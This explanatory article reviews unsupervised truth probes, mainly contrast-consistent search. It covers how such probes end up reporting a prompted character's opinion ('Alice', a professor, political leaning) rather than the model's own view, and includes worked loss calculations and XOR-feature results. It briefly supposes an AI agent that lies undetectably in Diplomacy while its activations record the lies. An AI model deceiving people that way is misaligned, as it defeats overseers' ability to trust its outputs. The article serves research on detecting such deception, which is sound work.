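# When unsupervised truth probes report a character's opinion instead of the model's own

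## What is an unsupervised truth probe, and whose beliefs is it meant to find?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model takes a statement to be true. An unsupervised probe is trained without labels that mark statements as correct or incorrect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and most of the later debate about unsupervised truth probes is about CCS.

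A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the surrounding text, usually the next word from the words before it. The network processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, each list is 4,096 numbers long. Some combinations of these numbers track recognisable properties of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, although nobody assigned them those meanings in advance. Researchers call a property represented this way a feature.

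A linear probe is about the simplest tool for finding a feature. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Training adjusts the probe's weights but doesn't change the language model.

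### Why look past the output, and why do without labels

A model's output is an unreliable guide to what the network has worked out. A model trained to imitate human text also reproduces common misconceptions. Further training on human ratings rewards a false answer as much as a true one if raters find it convincing. Burns and colleagues attribute both faults to the training objective, not to a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them. They also describe a more worrying case, in which an agent is trained to play Diplomacy, a board game where players gain by lying to one another. The agent might learn to send lies that no reader could detect, while its activations still recorded which messages were lies.

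So the target is what the network itself takes to be true, as distinct from what it predicts some person would say. Researchers disagree about whether a network has any such view. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) leave that question open. They want access to whatever in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, regardless of what it should be called.

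The obvious way to build a truth probe is to fit its weights to statements that people have marked true or false. But if the questions are hard enough that people get some of them wrong, the weights that fit best will predict what people believe, including their errors. A probe that tracked the truth would do worse in training than one that tracked opinion. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that models trained on human labels can copy human mistakes and that the problem may grow as the work moves beyond what people can check.

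Even perfect labels would not show what a model believes. They can record that cats are mammals, but no answer key exists for whether a particular network takes them to be mammals. Farquhar and colleagues write that establishing labels for what a model knows "is not currently a well-defined procedure". In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) therefore count it as an advantage of CCS that the method does not assume the model's truth-values agree with those of human annotators.

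Without labels, an unsupervised probe needs another way to pick the right direction from the thousands available. Burns and colleagues proposed using logical consistency. If the model takes a statement to be true, it should take the opposite statement to be false, and they expected few other features to behave this way.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions that have no answers attached. It turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is correct, but CCS has no label showing which. Other opposed answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the last word of each.

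**Normalisation.** The two texts differ in an obvious respect that has nothing to do with truth: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could satisfy every logical requirement by reading off that last word, giving 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. To remove the trace, CCS averages the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same separately for the "No" texts. Suppose a certain activation averages 5.0 over the "Yes" texts and 2.0 over the "No" texts, and the cat question gives 5.3 and 1.8. After normalisation the pair reads +0.3 and −0.2. What survives is how this question departs from the average question, and the hope is that the departure mostly reflects which answer is right. (The original implementation also rescales the numbers, which matters less.)

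**The loss.** The probe now turns each half of the pair into a probability. Write p(yes) for the probability that the text ending in "Yes" is true, and p(no) for the same with "No". Training searches for the weights that make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would meet that condition, so the second penalty, the confidence penalty, pushes at least one of the two probabilities towards zero. The confidence penalty isn't enough on its own either, because it would be zero for a probe that gave every text a probability of zero.

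Suppose the probe gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2 for the cat question. These add up to 1.1, slightly more than the 1 they should. The consistency penalty is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Other possible outputs compare as follows.

| p(yes), p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
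| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), since both estimate the chance that the answer is "Yes". With p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the probe's output is "Yes".

The probe in the last row of the table calls true whatever the first probe calls false. Its loss is still slightly lower, 0.02 against 0.05, because the original confidence formula favours low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrised version that gives the two probes the same loss. With either formula, training can sort the questions into two groups but cannot determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose between the two readings by scoring the probe both ways against the correct answers and keeping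 the better score.

That step uses only one bit of label information, but it raises the accuracy expected by chance above 50%. A probe with random weights that agrees with the correct answers 38% of the time is recorded as 62% accurate, because its answers are flipped. Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, found that such untrained probes were surprisingly accurate. Trained CCS probes still beat them, though not by a huge margin, and he argued that random probes are a fairer baseline than coin-flipping.

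Burns and colleagues described a way to name the groups without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that this joined statement falls into is therefore the false one. They presented this as possible in principle and did not rely on it in their evaluations. More than three years later, Canavan and colleagues, working with Llama 3.1 models, still use correct answers to decide which group is the true one.

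### How well it worked, and against what

The original tests covered six models released between 2019 and 2021, all far weaker than 2026 models, on ten datasets that included film and product reviews, topic classification, story completion and common-sense questions. CCS's truth accuracy, the share of questions on which the probe agrees with the correct label, averaged 71.2%. This average leaves out one model, T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%.

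Several simpler methods serve as baselines. One subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question and finds the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. It classifies questions on one side of zero as "Yes" and the rest as "No". Another, k-means, divides the same differences into two clusters of nearby points. Neither method uses logical constraints. Logistic regression, a linear probe trained with the correct labels, provides a ceiling for what a probe could extract.

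In the original tests, CCS scored well below the ceiling of 83.7% and only about one point above the top principal component, which reached 70.1%. This suggests that most of its accuracy comes from writing each question as a contrast pair, rather than from the logical loss that is supposed to set the method apart.

Later experiments by Schouten and Bloem support this. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, removing one penalty at a time. On film reviews, the full method scored 87%, the confidence penalty alone 81%, and the consistency penalty alone 60%. Their explanation is that a probe can only be confident along a direction in which the activations vary widely, so the confidence penalty steers it towards whatever varies most between texts. When the contrast pairs isolate truth well, truth is what varies most. On other data the method can fail outright, with accuracy ranging from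 100% on a set of simple comparisons to 54% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

Roger measured the loss on questions that the probes had not trained on. Always answering 0.4 gives a loss of 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant guess (the third row of the table above), and the trained probes sometimes did worse than that. They often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false. Accuracy stayed high because averaging can produce the right answer even when the two outputs contradict each other. For example, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.8 rates both halves true, but its averaged prediction is 0.55, which counts as a "Yes". It is hard to say that such a probe has found a coherent set of beliefs, even when most of its answers are right.

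There was some evidence that CCS did more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, the accuracy of the output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than from imitation of falsehood. A second test placed the candidate answer in the middle of the text, where the last-word output of DeBERTa, another of the six models, carried little information about it. In that test, CCS scored 93.7% on product reviews, against 71.6% for a method that used the output.

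*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which introduced CCS, acknowledges two limits. CCS can only work if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while processing the text, and it is unclear when both conditions hold. The paper also did not test CCS on a model that was lying.

### Correct answers and the model's own view

The loss does not specify whose belief the probe should find. It favors a feature that flips when the answer flips, and Schouten and Bloem point out that one would expect this consistency of any yes-or-no feature. That includes the opinions of a character, meaning a person the prompt describes or quotes. Suppose the text before the cat question concerns a woman named Alice, who is sure that cats are not mammals, and the network represents her opinion along with its own. A probe that read off Alice's opinion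 might give p(yes) = 0.1 and p(no) = 0.9. Its consistency penalty would be zero and its total loss 0.01, lower than the 0.05 of the probe that got the question right. Her opinion is a truth-like feature because it behaves under negation as a belief should. Burns expected such rival features and hoped to list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own belief.

Accuracy can't show whose beliefs a probe has found either, because it compares the probe with the world and not with the network. Suppose a model is mistaken about twenty out of a hundred questions. A perfect probe of the model's view would score 80%, while a perfect probe of what a well-informed person would say would score 100%. Ranking the two by accuracy would favor the second, even though the goal is to find the model's view. On easy questions, the correct answer, the model's view and the opinion of any sensible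 reader coincide, so a high score fits all of them equally well. The original datasets consisted largely of easy questions. In the film and product reviews, the "correct" answer was itself a fact about the reviewer's opinion.

To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter needs prompts in which someone gives an answer that differs from the correct one. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues wrote such prompts using a fictional character, Alice, who has opinions about film reviews.

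## What did the probes report when a character in the prompt had an opinion?

When a prompt stated Alice's opinion of a film review, unsupervised probes reported her opinion, and their output depended little on the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues published this result in December 2023. They also tested prompts that gave Alice political reasons to answer wrongly but did not include her answer. The results of this subtler test varied with the model, the method and even the probe's random starting weights.

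The three language models in these experiments are far weaker than those of 2026. Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. It is a base model, trained only to predict text. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, is one of the six that Burns and colleagues had used to test CCS. T5-FLAN-XXL is an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, meaning that Google trained it further to follow instructions. Comparing the two gives some idea of what that training changes.

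The questions came from three datasets that Burns and colleagues had also used. The questions in IMDb are about whether a film review is favourable, those in BoolQ are yes-or-no questions about a passage, and those in DBpedia are about which of two topics a short text covers. On each dataset, Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes and applied two simpler unsupervised methods, k-means and the top component from principal component analysis (PCA). For comparison, they used untrained probes as a floor and logistic regression as a ceiling.

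They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds, which for CCS means different starting weights, and reported all 50 runs. Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss. Reporting every run shows when the same training on the same data produces probes that track different things.

### When Alice states her opinion

The ordinary prompt contains a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment is positive or, in the other half of the contrast pair, negative. The modified prompt first introduces Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. The review is then followed by a sentence stating that Alice thinks it is positive or negative. After that, the prompt has the question "What do you think?" and the start of a reply, "I think it is", to which the researchers append "positive" or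 "negative". Both halves of the pair contain the same opinion from Alice and differ only in the last word.

The researchers assigned Alice's opinion at random, so she was right about half the time. This let them score every probe on both truth accuracy and Alice accuracy, and no probe could do well on both. If Alice gets 50 of 100 reviews right, any answer on the other 50 matches either her opinion or the correct label, but not both. The two scores can therefore add up to 150% at most, so a probe with 95% Alice accuracy has a truth accuracy of 55% or less. A probe that tracked Alice perfectly would have a truth accuracy of 50%, which is chance level.

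On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods had high truth accuracy with the ordinary prompt. Once Alice's opinion was in the text, all three predicted her opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. (The paper plots these accuracies for all the runs and gives no exact percentages in its text.)

In a cruder test by the same researchers, each prompt ended in a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and k-means tracked that word, as did a substantial number of CCS runs, with 100% accuracy, but other CCS runs did not. The CCS runs did not split this way with Alice's opinion, so an opinion about the question seems to have been a more reliable distraction than an unrelated word.

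Plots of the activations on their top three principal components help to explain the result. With Alice in the prompt, the activations formed two main groups, one for each opinion she could hold. Each group divided, less sharply, by the sentiment of the review. So the model still represented the sentiment, but Alice's opinion affected the activations more, and these methods tend to find whatever affects the activations most.

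The subgroups in the plots are better evidence than the labelled probe that the sentiment was still there. Farquhar and colleagues write that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, but they scored it on the same examples they had trained it on. A probe with thousands of weights can fit many labels that way, including some that the model doesn't represent in any useful sense.

The three methods failed together, although only CCS has a consistency penalty. CCS and PCA even gave the same answer more often than unrelated methods of equal accuracy would. For example, two unrelated methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. This suggests that the consistency penalty doesn't protect CCS from opinions like Alice's, since CCS should then have succeeded where PCA failed.

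The researchers wrote similar prompts for the other two datasets. For BoolQ, Alice was an expert at answering questions and said "true" or "false". For DBpedia, she was an expert at topic classification and named one of the two choices. The researchers describe a similar pattern across all the models and datasets, in which the unsupervised methods most often found Alice's view, although the instruction-tuned model needed a stronger prompt. BoolQ is a harder task, and the methods were not very accurate on it with Chinchilla even when the prompt was ordinary, so there was less accuracy for Alice's opinion to reduce.

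#### Does another layer help?

The main results for Chinchilla use activations from layer 30 of 80, and that layer might not be representative. The researchers repeated the film-review test and the others at other layers. With ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means generally did as well as CCS or better. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, the same problem appeared at every layer they examined.

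Vikrant Varma, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2024) that a model simulating other people might first work out what is true and only then what a given person would say. If so, beliefs found in earlier layers would be more likely to be true. The layer test doesn't support this idea, but it doesn't refute it. The test shows which feature was most prominent at each depth, and a model could compute the right answer early without making it prominent.

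#### How much did the prompt push?

This prompt strongly pushes the model towards Alice's answer. It describes her as an expert whom everyone copies and ends with a request for an opinion, so a model that predicts text well should predict that the next word will agree with hers. Varma also told Filan that the prompt nudges the model to complete the text in Alice's voice, and that the probe may only have learned what the next word will be. CCS would still have failed in that case, because it was meant to recover the truth when the output is misleading, but the probe would not have found a stored belief of Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might only register whether Alice's word and the appended word are the same.

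The modified prompt adds more than Alice's opinion. It also includes an introduction of Alice and a question to the reader, and wording alone can change a probe's accuracy, as the same researchers found with a prompt about a careful professor. The introduction could lower truth accuracy on its own. But it is identical whichever opinion Alice holds, so a probe could not use it to predict her opinion on a particular review. High accuracy on Alice's opinion therefore has to come from the sentence that states it.

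### How often Alice has to repeat herself

The researchers varied how many times the prompt stated Alice's view, from zero to seven, to see how much emphasis the effect needed. With zero statements, Alice still appears as an expert but expresses no opinion. With one, she thinks the review is positive (or negative). Later statements add, for example, that she finds the reviewer's views fully positive, that she is sure the reader agrees, and that the answer is clearly positive.

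The methods tracked Alice's opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B when the prompt stated it just once, but they needed more repetitions on T5-FLAN-XXL. The main comparison on that model used five statements, and even then the CCS runs were more divided than on the other two models.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports this because the two models are otherwise very similar, but it is only one pair. Their random-words test also supports it: "Banana" and "Shed" affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, although some CCS runs still tracked the random word. Varma told Filan that he would expect such words to affect instruction-tuned models less. He described Chinchilla as a fairly weak model trained only to predict text, and said a stray word could disrupt its predictions.

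This affects how far the result applies to later systems, because the chatbots people use have had extensive training after text prediction. The repetition test showed that instruction tuning doesn't reliably remove the effect. But bringing it out took a prompt that stated the same opinion five times in a row, which few real documents do.

### When Alice has not yet answered

Every prompt in the explicit test states Alice's answer outright. Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a clear marker, so the researchers designed another test, in which the prompt describes how Alice generally answers questions but doesn't state her answer to the final one.

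The experiment used DBpedia, whose texts fall into fourteen topics such as company, album, building and animal. Each prompt gives three worked examples, then a text to classify as one of two topics. In the default version, a character named Alice answers all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she correctly identifies an album by a rock band but gives the wrong answer for an audio company and a drinks company. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company" even when it is the usual answer, and she will avoid it again in the next example.

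The final text comes next, followed by "Alice says" and one of the two choices. Alice chooses the wrong option if the topic is a company and the correct one otherwise, so a model has to work out the topic to predict her answer.

Half the texts in this test were about companies and half were about the other thirteen topics. Researchers usually decide which of a probe's two groups is the true one by comparing both readings with the correct labels. That method would fail here for a probe that tracked Alice's opinion, because either reading would match the labels on half of the texts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the reading using only the non-company texts, where Alice is honest, and then examined the company texts separately.

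The table gives the scores that three idealised probes would get. The last one detects whether a text is about a company but can't tell the other thirteen topics apart, so its answers are random unless "company" is one of the options.

| What the probe tracks | Company texts | Other texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct topic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alice's answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
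| Whether the text is about a company | 100% | about 54% | about 77% |

(The 54% arises because the researchers drew the wrong option at random from the thirteen incorrect topics. For a text about something else, "company" is therefore on offer about one time in thirteen. The probe gets those cases right and half of the others.)

On Chinchilla with the default prompt, the methods were accurate on both kinds of text. With the anti-capitalist prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts, and the rest gave the correct topic. CCS still did relatively well on the other thirteen topics, so the probes that went wrong on companies had not simply stopped working. They showed the pattern in the second row of the table.

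PCA and k-means mostly stayed correct, even on companies. Both had followed Alice in the explicit test, just as CCS did, so her answer evidently had less influence when it was unstated. The researchers argue that the two methods were still at risk, because the anti-capitalist prompt produced four distinct clusters in the plots of the activations, which a method could divide either by the correct choice or by whether the text was about a company. They take the company division to represent Alice's opinion. But a model has good reason to represent whether a text is about a company whatever Alice thinks, and the default prompt had already produced some of this separation, though less than the anti-capitalist prompt did. I think the clusters suggest that another method could have gone wrong, but the evidence that one did comes from the CCS runs.

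The CCS probes split into two groups even though they differed only in their starting weights, and a user without labels would need some other way to tell which group a probe belonged to. The usual practice is to keep the run with the lowest loss. The paper doesn't report which group had the lower loss in this test, but Varma told Filan he thought that in the random-words test, the probes with the lower loss were the ones tracking "Banana" and "Shed". If he was right, choosing by loss would have made a user more likely to pick one of those probes.

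The prompt's wording also leaves some doubt about what counts as an error. The appended choice completes a sentence beginning "Alice says", and for a company text, that sentence is true only if the choice is the wrong topic. A probe that matched Alice's answer might therefore have been correctly judging whether the sentence about her was true. The default prompt has the same wording, but the ambiguity makes no difference there because Alice is always right.

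The other two models did not show Chinchilla's pattern. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the non-company texts and much better on the company texts, with or without the anti-capitalist explanation. These scores are close to the last row of the table, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. PCA and k-means behaved similarly. We can learn little about the effect of Alice's opinion when the methods fail at the task before she expresses one.

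On T5-FLAN-XXL the methods were accurate on both kinds of text under both prompts. The researchers suspect that repeating Alice's position would produce the effect, as it had in the explicit test, but they did not try it. The second most prominent division in the activations was between company and non-company texts, and the researchers thought the correct choice came first partly by luck. The evidence that a probe will report an opinion the prompt never states comes from slightly under half of the runs of one method on one model.

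### The search for political beliefs

The researchers also looked for a case that did not require inventing a character. Text on the internet comes from people with recognisable politics, and Varma gave Filan the example of a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not. After reading it, a model may expect more text from a Republican. If the next claim is false but Republicans tend to believe it, it is unclear whether the activations will more prominently reflect that the claim is false or that a Republican would believe it.

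In a forum post about the work, the researchers describe a dataset they built to test this. Its statements implied a political stance that goes along with certain mistaken beliefs, so a probe that had picked up the group's beliefs would rate those mistakes as true. The researchers could not show that this happened. Instead, they found many probes that were inconsistent with one another and not very accurate at anything. Varma told Filan that other attempts to find interesting failures had ended the same way. The team read the examples a probe had grouped together and tried to explain what they had in common, but usually couldn't.

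In the post, the researchers still put the chance that their original hypothesis was correct, that CCS can discover the beliefs of other people or entities, at about 90–95%, with one of them at 75%. They were less confident than before the experiment, but considered the results too messy to count heavily against the hypothesis. An inaccurate probe is indeed poor evidence either way, since it has found neither the truth nor the group's beliefs. But the search was the closest this work came to testing naturally occurring opinions, and it produced no positive case. The clear results all come from prompts in which the researchers had planted the opinion themselves.

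### Later models

A search found no published reruns of the Alice prompts on models from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. The closest later experiment, published by Canavan and colleagues in 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from 2024.

The researchers gave the model arithmetic word problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. The task was to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In the modified version, the prompt also said that the writer was unsure but that a professor had given a certain answer. The researchers chose at random which of the two solutions the professor's answer matched.

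The professor prompt is less leading than the Alice prompt, because the professor speaks once and nothing suggests that everyone copies him. It also prevents a probe from following him just by checking whether two words match, because he gives a number and the appended answer is "True" or "False".

Most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor's answer was in the prompt. The methods included CCS and PCA, as well as asking the model directly and training a probe on easy labelled examples. Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view was more prominent in the activations than punctuation or tense.

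A character's opinion can still interfere with probes on a newer model, but this experiment measured only how far accuracy fell, whereas Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often the probes agreed with Alice. A method can lose 10 points of accuracy and still match the mathematics more often than it matches the professor's opinion. The experiment also doesn't show whether instruction tuning protects a model, because this version of Llama had none. The researchers tried a refined form of normalisation, proposed in 2024, that groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor was present.

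A second test in the same study used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and for political stance. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the political label better than the factual one. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. A probe can therefore pick up political leaning instead of truth even when the prompt contains no character with an opinion. It is less clear whether the probes had found anyone's beliefs, because a probe that detects left-wing statements could give much the same answers as one that detects what a left-wing reader would accept.

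## How can a consistency test report the character's answer, and is that answer a belief?

CCS penalises a probe that gives both halves of a contrast pair the same probability. Alice's opinion is the same in both halves, so some readers thought the results Farquhar and colleagues published should have been impossible. The researchers replied that the probe reads the match feature, which records whether the appended answer is the same as Alice's, rather than her opinion alone. The match feature differs between the two halves.

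Suppose Alice thinks a review is positive and a probe outputs 0.9 whenever the prompt contains that opinion. It gives 0.9 to both the text ending in "positive" and the text ending in "negative". The consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, which is worse than the total loss of a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The averaged prediction is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, so this probe would be undecided about every review and wouldn't even predict Alice's opinion.

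### Why the match feature passes the test

There are four combinations of Alice's opinion and the appended answer. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Alice's opinion | Appended answer | Is her opinion positive? | Does the appended answer match hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 1 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 | 0 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 1 |

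A probe that outputs the last column assigns 1 to one member of every contrast pair and 0 to the other, so both penalties are zero. CCS then averages p(positive) and 1 − p(negative), which gives 1 when Alice's opinion is positive and 0 when it is negative. A probe that detects whether a label matches her opinion therefore predicts the opinion itself perfectly.

An exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two things is true. The match feature is the opposite, true when both answers are positive or neither is. A linear probe that can detect one can detect the other if its weights are reversed, so researchers call both "XOR".

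The same construction works for any way of sorting the questions into two groups. This is Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, by any rule at all, and define a probe by p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then:

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

averaged prediction = [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h

If h is the correct answer, the probe is the one Burns and colleagues hoped to find. If h is Alice's opinion, it is the match probe in the table. The loss is also zero if h is 1 for reviews with an even number of words.

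A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. With a symmetrised confidence penalty, replacing each output p with 1 − p in both halves of any chosen set of question pairs leaves a trained probe's loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.02 before and after. Someone could therefore choose which pairs to flip so that the probe sorted the dataset in whatever way they liked.

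The theorems describe which probes would have a low loss if they existed. They don't establish that a linear probe can compute a given h, or that training would find it. (A linear probe's outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1, so in practice the loss only approaches zero.) For a linear probe to sort reviews by whether their word count is even, the network would have to compute that property and combine it with the appended answer, and there is little reason to expect that it does. Theorem 1 removes one argument for CCS, that the loss itself singles out truth. Which feature a probe finds then depends on what the activations contain and how prominent each feature is.

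### A worked example with four activations

Normalisation doesn't remove the match feature, although it is meant to remove the trace of the appended answer. A made-up network with four activations shows why.

Let s be the appended answer, a Alice's opinion and t the correct answer, each +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The product sa is +1 when the appended answer matches Alice's opinion and −1 when it doesn't, and st is +1 when the appended answer is correct and −1 when it isn't. Suppose the network's activations are (s, a, 3sa, st), where the 3 makes agreement with Alice more prominent than correctness. Suppose also that Alice is right half the time and that positive and negative are equally common, so a and t both average zero.

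| Step | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, a, 3a, t) | (−1, a, −3a, −t) |
| Average over all such texts | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| After subtracting the average | (0, a, 3a, t) | (0, a, −3a, −t) |

Normalisation removes s, as intended. It can't remove 3sa, because that number is +3 for half of the "positive" texts and −3 for the other half, so its average is already zero. Subtracting the "negative" activations from the "positive" ones then gives (0, 0, 6a, 2t). The feature for Alice's opinion alone cancels, but the match feature still contributes her opinion, as 6a.

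The variance is 36 along the third activation and 4 along the fourth, so the top principal component is the third activation. Classifying by its sign gives an Alice accuracy of 100% and a truth accuracy of 50%. K-means splits the points the same way, because they lie further apart along that axis.

CCS doesn't explicitly favor high variance, but its loss has a similar effect. A probe with a weight of 1 on the third activation outputs about 0.95 and 0.05 for the two halves, for a loss of about 0.002. The same weight on the fourth activation gives about 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. Both probes are perfectly consistent, but the match probe is more confident at the same weight. The truth probe would need a larger weight to be as confident.

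More thorough normalisation along these lines won't solve the problem. The feature CCS is meant to find, st, is also a product with the appended answer, so it survives normalisation for the same reason sa does. A step that removed every such product would remove st too.

#### Rescaling doesn't equalise features

The original method also divides each activation by its standard deviation. In the example above, that would shrink 3sa to sa, and the two features would tie. But Farquhar and colleagues scaled each activation separately, and a real feature is usually spread over many activations.

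Suppose the probe receives the same two features mixed in two activations, 3sa + st and 3sa − st. Each activation has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so normalisation divides both by the same number. Adding them then recovers Alice's opinion and subtracting them recovers the correct answer, with Alice's signal still three times as large. Rescaling would equalise the features only if each had its own activation.

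### Do networks really contain such features?

The explanation works only if the network represents a combination of two features, s and a, in a form that a linear probe can read. Having one direction for s and another for a is not enough, because no weighted sum of the two separates matching pairs from non-matching ones.

The activations for the Alice prompts must have contained some such combination. Any number that depends only on s and a can be written as c₀ + c₁s + c₂a + c₃sa. Normalisation removes the first two terms, and taking the difference within a pair removes the third, leaving 2c₃a. The same holds for CCS, because its averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when the "positive" text gets the higher probability. An unsupervised linear probe can therefore predict Alice's opinion accurately from her statement only if the activations contain an sa term.

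The sa term can arise without a dedicated comparison. For example, an activation that is 1 when both answers are positive and 0 otherwise equals (1 + s + a + sa)/4, which contains an sa term. Many ordinary computations would produce some sa term in this way.

Rohin Shah, one of the 2023 researchers, suggested more broadly that models often represent the exclusive-or of two features along with the features themselves. Sam Marks, who had questioned the CCS results, thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) that Shah was right.

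Marks used Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, and 3,000 short statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated ("The city of Turin is not in Italy"). He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the others, then trained linear probes with labels on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both (an exclusive-or). It is hard to see what use the model would have for that combination. He also subtracted separate averages for the negated and unnegated statements, much as CCS does for its two answers. Probes could then no longer detect "not" on its own, but they could still detect the exclusive-ors.

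If such combinations were as prominent as the features they combine, ordinary probes should fail very often. Suppose a probe for truth is trained only on statements that begin with "Bob:". Among those statements, the true ones are also the ones that are "either true or said by Alice, but not both", so the probe would put equal weight on both features. On statements that begin with "Alice:", the two features are opposites, so they would cancel out and accuracy would drop to 50%. Marks found no such drop when he trained probes on one speaker's statements and tested them on the other's, although probes trained on unnegated statements did transfer poorly to negated ones.

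These results are probably compatible, because exclusive-ors exist but are faint. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. The exclusive-or also seems to depend on something the model learned, because a probe for it did no better than 75% when Marks shuffled the network's weights.

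That 75% is a useful baseline because a probe can reach it even if the model doesn't represent the exclusive-or. "At least one is true" agrees with "exactly one is true" in three cases out of four, and a linear probe can compute "at least one is true" from the two features alone. Two commenters on Marks's post tried to replicate the result and mostly failed to beat 75%. One used product reviews with an unnamed model and got above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the exclusive-or, though they called this preliminary. The other found that Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only in its last layer and only at one point in its training. So the strong version of the claim, that models represent the exclusive-or of any two features they represent, is doubtful.

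Researchers do not agree on why the combinations that do appear are there. Shah thought some are useful to the model and others are side effects of other computations. Marks leaned towards side effects, with many features each carrying a little of the signal, but said he remained confused. *Compressed Computation*, a 2025 study of a toy network, proposes that the circuits that compute "both are true" also make exclusive-ors readable, but only with larger weights. In its worked example, the largest weight is 4 for a single feature and about 13 for the exclusive-or. Training methods that penalise large weights would then favour the single feature, which would explain why supervised probes usually generalise.

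CCS doesn't have that protection. The single features drop out first, so CCS can select only among products of a feature and the appended answer. Farquhar and colleagues also trained their probes without penalizing large weights.

The Alice result depends on much less than the general claim does. An answer someone has already given helps predict the next one, so comparing the two is clearly useful for a text predictor. Shah made a similar point to Marks, saying he considered "true according to Alice" a far more natural thing for a model to represent than a combination of "true" and "banana".

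### Removing the match feature by clustering

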